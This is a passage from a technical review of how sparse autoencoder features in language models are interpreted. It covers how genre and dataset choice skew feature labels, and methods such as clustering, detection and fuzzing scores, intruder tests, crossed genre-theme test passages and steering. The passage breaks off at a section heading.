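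Even feature 133 seems to follow immersive, in-character writing, which is common in fiction but can occur elsewhere, rather than a genre in the ordinary sense. It fired in only 45% of samples where the model played an English teacher, but in at least 97.5% for the other three characters. It also fired in 23% of ordinary assistant samples where the user expressed stress, and in some of these the assistant used theatrical language or stage directions.

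The study also found features for tone, such as formal, childlike or gritty writing, with 5 in layer 9 and 48 in layer 17. Features for particular subjects, such as teaching or heavy machinery, rose from 2 in layer 9 to 24 in layer 17 and 42 in layer 22. The researchers classified features by the effect of steering with them, and the counts depend on their filters. Still, subject and tone have partly separate features in this model, so it's reasonable to ask whether a puzzling feature follows subject or tone.

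### Features whose content changes with the passage

The features discussed so far each keep the same meaning across texts, even if that meaning is hard to identify. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes features whose meaning may change from text to text. The paper studies *dense* features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Many come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions, and each pair represents positive and negative values along one line.

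Some pairs of features in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In one passage, the first member of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these *context-binding* features track which idea is active, and that the passage determines what those ideas are. On this view, the feature works a little like the word "she", which refers to different people in different stories.

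To test the idea, they gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and let it write a continuation, with and without steering towards each member of a pair. A language model then judged which member's activating text the continuation resembled. For the pair above, 4.3% of the judgements were unclear when the activating text came from the same passage, compared with 71.1% when it came from other passages. Across the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the unclear share ranged from 2.4% to 5.1% for the same passage and from 53% to 80% for other passages.

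Automatic labels varied in the same way. When a language model saw five examples from a single text, it described one feature of the pair as being about a rock band, a series of novels, or trauma in children, depending on the text. When the five examples came from different texts, its descriptions were as vague as a reference to a specific action or event. Someone who read examples from only one document could therefore end up with a precise and confident label that doesn't fit the next document.

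These features might also represent something constant that is too abstract for the labelling model to name. For instance, the pair above might distinguish background information (casino facts and healthcare) from current events (a sale and a press conference). Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out an abstract meaning, and they explained fewer than half of the dense features they found.

Context binding could make one feature fire on a love affair in one text and a commando raid in another because each is the current topic. It probably doesn't explain feature 93143, which fires at less than a seventieth of the rate that Sun and colleagues call dense, and whose labels are specific and fairly similar to one another. Context binding is a more plausible explanation for a feature that fires very often and gets a different label every time someone draws new examples.

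### One neuron, three meanings

A unit can seem to mean different things depending on which collection of text a researcher inspects, even if the unit behaves consistently. The classic demonstration is the 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to songs on Quora and to dated events in Wikipedia. In the novels, its strongest examples were sentences in which a character takes out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each collection, taken alone, suggested a clear but different meaning.

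To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the highest-scoring sentences along a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how they had been selected. The figures show how often both annotators found a pattern.

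| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 14% |

The top sentences for a random direction looked as meaningful as those for a neuron, although there is no particular reason for a random direction to represent a concept. The main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to include several from the same cluster. These sentences do have something in common, but the direction needn't represent it. So a clear pattern among a feature's top examples is weak evidence that the feature represents a single concept.

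On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators' descriptions included military conflict and war history for the Wikipedia sentences, and flirtation and relationships for the novels. The study lists these descriptions by collection, so it doesn't show whether any one neuron had both kinds of pattern. If one did, a researcher who looked only at Wikipedia could call it a "war" neuron, while one who looked only at novels could call it a "romance" neuron.

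The study also gives evidence that some relationships between a neuron's activation and particular words hold only within one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. In a single collection, word frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections. They call a direction that tracks a concept in only one collection a *dataset-level* concept. For example, a dataset-level "military" direction would track military content in an encyclopaedia but not in a novel.

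These results don't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders. The study used neurons and random directions in BERT's final layer, with one list of activations for each whole sentence. An autoencoder feature has a learned threshold and may not fire on a collection at all, whereas a neuron always has a top sentence, however weakly it activates. But someone who reads a feature's top examples from one collection runs much the same risk.

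### What the collection leaves out

The mix of genres in a collection can change what a feature seems to mean. Suppose a feature fires only on romance fiction and military text, equally often and equally strongly on each. In a collection that is 2% military text and 0.01% romance, one firing in 201 comes from romance. A random sample of twenty firings would contain no romance about 90% of the time, and the feature would look purely military. In a collection of novels with the proportions reversed, it would look like a feature for romance alone.

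Both observers read the examples correctly, but they don't know how often the feature fires per token *within* each genre. Here, that rate is the same for both genres. Reporting it separately for each genre would reveal the second half of the feature's behaviour, if the collection contains enough of the rarer genre to estimate the rate.

Combining collections only partly solves the BERT problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addressed it by using the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and by checking that the strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the examples could still all come from one part of the Pile if a neuron reached its highest activations only there. For example, if a feature fires at 10 on military reports and at 6 on love scenes, its strongest examples could all be military reports.

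Wang and colleagues looked at web text and chat conversations separately. On the web, the toxic persona feature fired on quotations from unsavoury characters. In chat, it fired on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona. From one set of examples alone, a reader might have concluded that the feature represents offensive dialogue (web) or jailbreaks (chat). Together, the examples support the researchers' interpretation that it represents a type of character the model can portray.

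Similarly, three of the sarcasm features fired on different kinds of sarcastic writing on the web, but in chat all three fired most strongly on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Someone with only the chat data would have had trouble telling them apart. The web text Wang and colleagues inspected also differed from the text they had used to train the autoencoder, so even the two collections together may not include everything the features respond to.

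Several labels for a feature can agree and still be incomplete if the examples behind them leave out a genre. The four models that labelled feature 93143 probably used similar examples from one collection, so their labels would tend to miss the same genres, such as recent romance novels.

### The autoencoder's training text

The choice of text also affects which features exist in the first place. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The only difference was the text, which came from the Pile for one autoencoder and from chat conversations for the other. Each explained more of the variance in the model's activations on its own kind of text:

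| Training text | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The features themselves differed more than you might expect from a gap of six or seven points. Kissane and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. In the chat dictionary, the feature most important for rebuilding this direction fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile dictionary, one of the three most important features fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to rebuild the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

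The Pile dictionary did have a feature related to harm, but it was coarser, often firing on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than specifically at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suspect this is because harmful *requests* are rare in the Pile, while text that mentions harm is common. A dictionary of limited size can reduce its error more by representing the common pattern.

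The autoencoder's training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat text using the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat-trained model. Training text also mattered for Llama 3.1 8B, where dictionaries trained on ordinary pre-training text yielded fewer features relevant to misalignment than those trained on mixtures that included chat.

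The same thing could happen with genres. An autoencoder trained on text with few love stories might represent secret affairs only with a coarse feature for scheming, which also fires on raids and robberies. One trained on novels might separate affairs from robberies but lump together every kind of military operation. The language model would be the same in both cases. A feature that covers several genres may therefore reflect what was common in the autoencoder's training text rather than how the language model divides up the subject.

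Retraining the autoencoder on a balanced mixture of fiction and military writing would be a useful but imperfect test. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes the known problem that autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's own training data often learn artefacts of that text. Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder of each kind on a single small model, so some of the differences they found could be due to the random seed. Much larger dictionaries might have room for both common and rare patterns.

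### Do labels survive a change of wording?

A label such as "Olympic athletes" implies that the feature fires on Olympic athletes however someone writes about them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this by keeping the meaning of sentences fixed while changing their wording, language or script. Serbian is especially useful for testing changes of script because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without losing anything.

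The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, each with a paraphrase that native speakers had checked. At each layer of Gemma 3 27B, Karne recorded which features fired on the last token of each sentence. Similarity was the number of features that fired on both versions divided by the number that fired on either. Averaged over the layers, it was 0.73 for a change of script, 0.63 for a change of wording in English and 0.50 for a change from Serbian to Russian. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore depend on meaning to some extent, but even an English paraphrase changes a good part of the set of features that fire.

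Karne then selected features that had automatic labels describing a subject and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If the labels were complete, these features should also have fired on the other versions. The table shows how often they did not fire.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
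| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, fired on every form of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The label contained no hint of this exception. Labels from a second language model led to nearly the same results, so a single poor labeller probably isn't the cause.

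The method exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other languages. Every selected feature had already fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, which made it more likely to fire on another version in either language. Karne therefore treats the measured gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither script was used to select the features. By layer 53, the features failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin version, although the sentences were otherwise identical.

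A feature for athletes might fire on the skier's name but not on the last token of the sentence, and this would count as a miss because only the last token is checked. Changing the word order could also cause a miss without changing what the feature represents. The difference between scripts is harder to explain this way, since the word order stays the same.

Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that were less common in the model's training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in recent snapshots, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. The ranking of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training data to test it.

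Genre could have a similar effect. A feature for covert operations might fire reliably on news reports but miss the same events in a rarer style, such as a verse epic. It would then detect the concept only within some genres, as in the middle column of the first table. Karne's experiment didn't test this, since the paraphrases weren't meant to change the genre. Liu and colleagues offer a partial comparison, in which the genre stays the same and the language changes. Ablating the storytelling features they had found with English text also harmed Gemma's ability to complete stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama the effect was significant only in English. How far a feature generalises may therefore depend on the model as well as on the text.

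The same method would work for feature 93143. Someone could write up a jewel theft as a scene in a novel, a police report and a news item, then do the same for an innocent delivery of jewellery. The Neuronpedia labels for the feature list subjects, so if they are right, it should fire on all three versions of the theft and none of the delivery. The title "Clandestine Operation *Framing*" could also refer to a manner of writing, and a feature for suspenseful narration might fire on the novel versions of both the theft and the delivery.

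If the feature didn't fire on the police report, that would show its label is too broad, but the model might still represent the theft. As Karne points out, a more general feature may fire where a specific one doesn't. The test should therefore record which other features fire on the report, especially any that don't fire on the novel's version of the same theft.

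## How can text examples separate a mixed feature from a broad one?

A researcher can start by collecting passages that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, then sort them into groups and describe each group. The researcher can then test the descriptions on other passages, including some that don't activate the feature. These steps mostly produce hypotheses. To find out whether two kinds of text activate the feature for the same reason, the researcher usually has to write new passages that separate traits that normally occur together, such as military vocabulary and secrecy.

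### Sampling at every strength

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages in a collection, 600 of them fiction and 400 military. Its activations are spread evenly from 0 to 6 on the fiction passages and from 2 to 10 on the military ones. The 200 passages above 6, including the top 20, are then all military. A labelling model that is shown only those 20 will produce a label like "military operations", which leaves out the 600 fiction passages.

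Dividing the same 1,000 passages into four equal groups by strength shows what the top 20 hide:

| Group | Activation | Fiction | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 5.7–10 | 33 | 217 |
| Second quarter | 4.0–5.7 | 167 | 83 |
| Third quarter | 2.3–4.0 | 167 | 83 |
| Weakest quarter | 0–2.3 | 233 | 17 |

Five passages from each quarter would include about 12 from fiction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, sampled 20 passages per feature this way for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 16,384 features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used five passages from each quarter plus up to ten of the strongest, and tested the descriptions on different articles from those used to write them. Otherwise, a description could score well by repeating details of the passages it came from.

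A sample of 20 passages can miss a small part of a mixture. If one kind of text accounts for a share s of the feature's firings, the probability that n random examples include none of it is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a share of 10%, that probability is 12% with 20 examples and 0.5% with 50.

Weak activations are also harder to interpret. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature of a small model, SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fired inside the documentation of Python programs. At lower activations, it fired in many kinds of text unrelated to code. The fiction in the constructed case could be similar noise, but noise should include about the same share of fiction as the whole collection. If fiction makes up 10% of the collection and 93% of the weakest quarter, the feature is responding to something more common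 in fiction.

A feature that responds to different content at different strengths isn't necessarily mixed, either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another. When the four came from the strongest tenth and the odd one from the weakest, the model picked out the odd one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This rules out the idea that most features represent one concept that is either present or absent. But a feature for secrecy could respond weakly to a whispered remark and strongly to a conspiracy, which would be easy to tell apart.

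Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit which fires on several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations differ clearly between them. Their separability score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the unit's activation distributions for the different concepts. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For news topics, it averaged 0.37 for Gemma 2 2B's own units and 0.65 for the features in a dictionary of about 16,000.

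The feature in the constructed case would also score 0.65, because its strongest activations are all on military text and its weakest are all on fiction. It would get that score whether or not the two kinds of passage shared a theme, so separability can't distinguish a broad feature from a mixed one. Separability is still useful for suppressing one concept while leaving another alone, which is how Fereidouni and colleagues apply it.

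### Grouping the passages

Most labelling methods write only one description per feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, let each unit have several descriptions instead. Their method, PRISM, works in four steps:

1. It samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation.
2. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
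3. A language model reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and describes what they have in common.
4. The method measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another. Low similarity suggests a mixed unit.

One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, received descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

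Kopf and colleagues tested a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then measured how often the unit responded more strongly to these texts than to unrelated ones. A useless description should score about 0.5. They tested about 60 units in each of four models.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier single-description method |
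|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one favours PRISM. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' descriptions, the best of five still scored 0.65, so the improvement to 0.85 is real but smaller than it looks. Autoencoder features show no sign of improvement. This may be partly due to the measure, because the published formula gives no credit for ties, and a sparse feature will often be at zero on both texts.

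The Gemma Scope features had the most similar group descriptions of all the units tested, which fits other evidence that autoencoders reduce mixing. But low similarity doesn't show that a feature is mixed. The algorithm always returns five groups, and it sorts excerpts by overall meaning, so it will tend to separate them by subject and genre. A broad feature for secrecy might produce groups about love affairs, espionage and surprise parties, with descriptions as different as those of a mixed feature.

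PRISM also samples only strong activations. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best description's score fell from 0.85 in the top quarter of the distribution to 0.69 in the bottom quarter. Clustering examples from the whole range would be better for finding a weak second concept, but the descriptions would probably be less accurate.

Clustering is most useful for showing what a single description would have to cover. If the groups in the constructed case are "hidden love affairs" and "covert raids", secrecy is an obvious candidate for that description. A mixture is more likely if the groups are "declarations of love" and "troop movements". Either explanation still needs testing.

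### Scoring a description

Two common tests measure how well a description predicts where a feature fires. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a given passage. In *fuzzing*, some words in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. Kim and colleagues point out that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the description captures the context but not the particular words.

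Detection scores depend heavily on which passages are tested. Suppose we test the constructed feature on 50 passages that activate it, 30 of them fiction and 20 military, and 50 random passages that do not. The label "military operations" fits only the 20 military passages. If it also correctly rules out nearly all of the non-activating passages, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is about 70%. If the 50 activating passages all came from the top of the activation range, the same label would score nearly 100%.

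The label "fiction or military text" would also score very well. It fits all 50 activating passages, and if it fits only 5% of the silent passages, its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. Detection measures how accurately a label predicts activation, and a label that lists two unrelated things can predict a mixed feature perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature represents one concept, even when the test covers the whole activation range.

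Fuzzing tests can also be passed without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The activating examples were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the description.

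The stored tests don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. The exact figure depends on that reconstruction, but a rule that only counted the marks depended on it less and scored 0.969.

The language models don't seem to have used the shortcut. It gave the wrong answer in only 16 examples for each model, and the models rarely followed it there. Their scores may be fair, but a score is hard to interpret unless we know how well a test-taker could do without the description. Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that doesn't use the description.

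Another check is to give the scoring model a different feature's description. On passages cut at random positions, one model's predicted activation strengths correlated with the real values at 0.331 when it had the correct description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's.

*Intruder tests* don't require a description of the feature. In Paulo and Belrose's version, a judge sees five passages, four that activated a feature at about the same strength and one that didn't, and picks the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, for 56 features from SmolLM2-135M. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature closely followed theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

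This test seems well suited to finding mixed features, but a two-part mixture can pass it. In the middle of the constructed feature's range, two thirds of the passages are fiction. Someone who notices only genre might be asked to find a recipe placed among four passages from that range.

| The four activating passages | How often | Chance of finding the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| All from one genre | 21% | 100% |
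| Three from one genre, one from the other | 49% | 50% |
| Two from each | 30% | 100% |

Only the three-to-one split makes the test hard, because the single passage looks as out of place as the recipe does. Overall accuracy is about 75%, which is higher than the human average on real features. At the top of the range, where every passage is military, accuracy would be 100%. A low score shows that a feature is hard to interpret, but a feature that combines two clear concepts can still score well.

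People who read the examples spot incoherent features better than the scores do. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours judging features, and software extended their judgements to the rest of the dictionary. They estimated that 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. When the team used score thresholds alone, 58% of the features that a slower review had found incoherent were classified as well explained.

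Kim and colleagues warn that their categories did not include mixed features, so a reader who saw half love scenes and half field reports might have called the feature noisy. The order of reading also mattered. One researcher read the automatic descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgements, while the two who read the examples first did not have this problem.

### Rare features and dominant ones

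Even a fair scoring method can fail if the feature hardly ever fires in the test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In that case, the description "Socrates" and almost any other description would get a perfect score, because they would correctly predict that the feature never fires in the sample.

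An alternative is *Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation* (DAME). In each question, a language model reads a description of a feature and three text examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and has to order the examples by activation strength. The score is the fraction of questions with all three in the right order. Random guessing would score one in six on average.

DAME also reports results separately by *dominance*, a feature's share of all the activation on a token:

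dominance of feature i = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

Averaged over many tokens, this measures how much of the autoencoder's description of the text depends on the feature. An ordinary average over features gives equal weight to a feature that fires constantly and one that hardly ever fires. In the autoencoders Zhang and Wang examined, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the activation.

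Researchers tested more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 features. Descriptions of the most dominant quarter of features led to the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and remained when the researchers compared features that fired about equally often. In artificial data with 128 known concepts, where no language model had to judge anything, the most dominant features were also significantly less aligned with a single concept in 71 of 105 autoencoders.

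Two designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant difference on real models. Zhang and Wang suspect this was because their settings let too many features fire at once, since JumpReLU showed the effect most strongly in the artificial data. A researcher should therefore be a little more suspicious of a tidy label on a feature that accounts for much of the activation.

DAME still can't distinguish a mixed feature from a broad one. Its descriptions come from the 20 strongest examples, so it would again describe the constructed feature as "military operations". A scoring model could use that description to rank military passages above fiction and often be right, even though the description omits most of what activates the feature. A more complete description, "fiction or military text", might score worse because it doesn't indicate which of the two activates the feature more strongly. Zhang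 and Wang acknowledge that predicting a feature's behaviour doesn't establish how many concepts the feature represents.

### Near misses

The choice of passages where a feature does not fire matters as much as the choice of passages where it does. Quirke and colleagues examined one feature with perfect detection and fuzzing scores, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is either on or off. According to its description, the feature responded to "search" and related words in the sense of looking for something. It fired on "searching", "looking" and "quest", but not on some other uses of the same words, including one "Search" in a list of book titles.

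Random silent passages are unlikely to reveal such exceptions. If one passage in 500 contains "search" and the feature fails to fire on a fifth of these, only one passage in 2,500 is an exception. A sample of 50 silent passages would include an exception about 2% of the time. The test therefore needs *near misses*, passages that resemble the activating ones or fit the description but don't activate the feature.

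One way to find passages that show a feature's limits is to compare it with a similar feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* collected passages in which a feature with a similar direction fired but the feature under test did not. For feature 93143, the neighbouring feature for deception and entrapment would be a good choice. A passage about luring a victim under false pretences that activates only the neighbour would show where the label "clandestine operation" stops applying.

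Writing new text to fit a label can also show that the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, and a better description named the programming language Dart. Another feature's automatic description was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels fit the strongest examples but would have misled anyone who used them to predict what else activates the feature.

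### Crossing genre with theme

In ordinary text, genre, theme and vocabulary tend to vary together. Military passages often contain "mission" and "target", whether or not they involve a secret plan. To separate the three, a researcher can write passages with every combination of them.

For example, one story might follow a jilted bride who secretly plots to ruin her former fiancé, and another a couple arguing about where to live. One military passage might describe commandos approaching a radar station at night, and another a quartermaster counting boots. A researcher can then repeat this contrast in genres that were absent from the feature's top examples. A business report could describe a company secretly buying a rival's shares, or its annual results. Family emails could plan a surprise party or an ordinary picnic.

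To test whether shared wording makes the feature fire, half of the passages of each kind should use suspect words such as "mission", "target" and "escape", and the other half should avoid them. For example, an email about a picnic can call an errand a "mission".

The table shows the percentage of passages that each of four features should fire on if a feature fires on 90% of passages that contain what it represents and on 5% of the rest.

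| Passage | Secret plans in any text | Mixture of romance and military language | Mixture of fictional plots and covert raids | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, secret plan | 90 | 90 | 90 | 48 |
| Fiction, no secret plan | 5 | 90 | 5 | 48 |
| Military, secret plan | 90 | 90 | 90 | 48 |
| Military, no secret plan | 5 | 90 | 5 | 48 |
| Third genre, secret plan | 90 | 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Third genre, no secret plan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 48 |

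The mixture of romance and military language can be identified because it fires as readily on passages without a secret plan as on passages with one. The feature for shared words fires on about half the passages of every kind, but splitting them by vocabulary would show that it fires on 90% of those with the words and 5% of those without. Only the third genre can separate a broad feature for secret plans from a mixture of fictional plots and covert raids, because the mixture has no part that covers a company takeover.

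Forty passages of each kind would be enough to detect differences this large, since the standard error of each percentage would be at most 8 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference could take 200 or more passages of each kind.

The passages should also be about the same length, because longer ones will contain more stray firings. Feature 93143 fires on one token in 730. If its firings were scattered at random, a 128-token passage would have a 16% chance of containing one, and a 512-token passage would have a 50% chance. Real firings come in clumps, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the effect of length. The results should also include the strength of each activation. If a language model writes the passages, someone should check that it hasn't put "secret" into every passage with a plan.

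Firing in the third genre is stronger evidence than silence. If a feature fires on the hidden takeover but not on the annual results, a defender of the mixture has to add a third part to it, and a fourth if the surprise party activates it too. Silence has more possible explanations:

- The concept may be narrower than "secret plan". A takeover has an opponent and a surprise party doesn't, so a feature that fires only on the takeover might represent secret plans against someone.
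- A more specific feature may have fired instead, as happens in feature absorption.
- The dictionary may divide one concept by context. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding* and describe two features with similar directions, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text but only 7 times together. A dictionary could similarly have one feature for secret plans in business and another for secret plans in stories.

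If another feature fires on the takeover but not on the annual results, and its direction is close to the original feature's, the model may be representing the same idea in both genres.

For feature 93143, GPT-5's label could include the takeover, while Gemini's probably doesn't. A few dozen short business reports might decide between them.

### Letting a model write the examples

The crossed test covers only the themes and genres that its designers thought to include. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead generate examples from the feature itself. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text whose activations point along it. The training rewarded each text by how closely the original model's activations on it matched the direction,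 so it needed no human labels. Anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model.

Researchers tried to generate texts that would activate each of 512 features from a dictionary of about 131,000. With eight attempts per feature, they succeeded for 89% of the features. For about 30%, the best generated text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. If a generated love scene activated a feature like 93143, that would show that romance can activate it, even if none of the feature's published examples is a love scene.

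The method is worse at showing everything a feature responds to. In 64 attempts, it never activated 6.5% of the features. It had particular trouble with rare features and with those that depend on a position in a list or table. It failed on 29% of the list and table features, compared with 0.1% of the topic features. The generated texts were also repetitive. By one measure of diversity, eight of them were equivalent to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for examples found by searching the collection.

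That lack of variety made the descriptions too narrow. Descriptions based on generated texts matched 38% of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from the collection. Choosing the generated texts for variety instead of strength didn't close the gap.

The training rewards the single best match, so for the constructed feature it would probably produce one military passage after another, like the top 20. Eight generated heist passages wouldn't show that feature 93143 doesn't fire on romance, but they could be good starting points for the crossed test. A researcher could rewrite one that makes the feature fire as a love story or a business report, keeping the secret plan, and see whether the feature still fires.

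## What does a feature's effect on the model's output add?

The texts that activate a feature show when it fires, but not what later layers do with it. Training doesn't require the feature's direction to make the model more likely to write about the subject of those texts.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two subjects. A reader would call it a business feature from its top examples alone, but might call it a military one from its effect alone.

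Researchers study the output side with three main tools: the logit lens, steering and attribution.

### The logit lens

The promoted output words on a feature's web page come from a calculation called the *logit lens*. It skips the layers between the feature and the output, and applies the model's last step straight to the feature's direction d:

scores = U · LN(d)

U is the matrix of output weights, and LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't need any text.

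*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B whose top promoted words include forms of "mission". The list also includes "statement", "Impossible" and "Viejo", which follow "mission" in a business phrase, a film title and the name of a Californian city, so the feature may not be about military operations, as "mission" alone might suggest. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept writing "statement". The list had mixed a word the feature detects with words that tend to follow it.

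To find out how common each role is, they gave features two scores. The *input score* is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 promoted tokens. The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature really promotes those 20. After a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", the researchers took the promoted token that the model ranked highest and calculated

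P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers. Few features scored high on both.

Feature 93143 is in layer 20 of 42, just under halfway through its model, where the logit lens is unreliable. So the code fragments among the words it promotes are only weak evidence against its label.

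### Steering

Steering tests a direction in the running model. Danilov and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token:

x ← x + α · m · d

Here m is the feature's highest activation in their data, and α is the steering strength, set to 2 or −2 in their experiments. A judge then compares the steered text with the model's ordinary output.

Setting a feature to zero is gentler than steering, but it can hide the feature's role because other features may represent the same concept, or the model may recover the information from another token. In a preliminary check by Danilov and colleagues, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. Steering avoids this problem but may create activations that no ordinary text would produce.

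Steering can also show that a feature follows a word rather than an idea. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied a Llama 3.1 8B feature labelled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin". They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model mentioned a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, it mentioned a casket instead. The model kept the idea but changed the word, so the feature seems to represent the letters "coff". Similarly, if a romance-and-military feature only tracked the word "engagement", suppressing it should make the model drop the word but still write about the wedding or the battle.

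### Attribution

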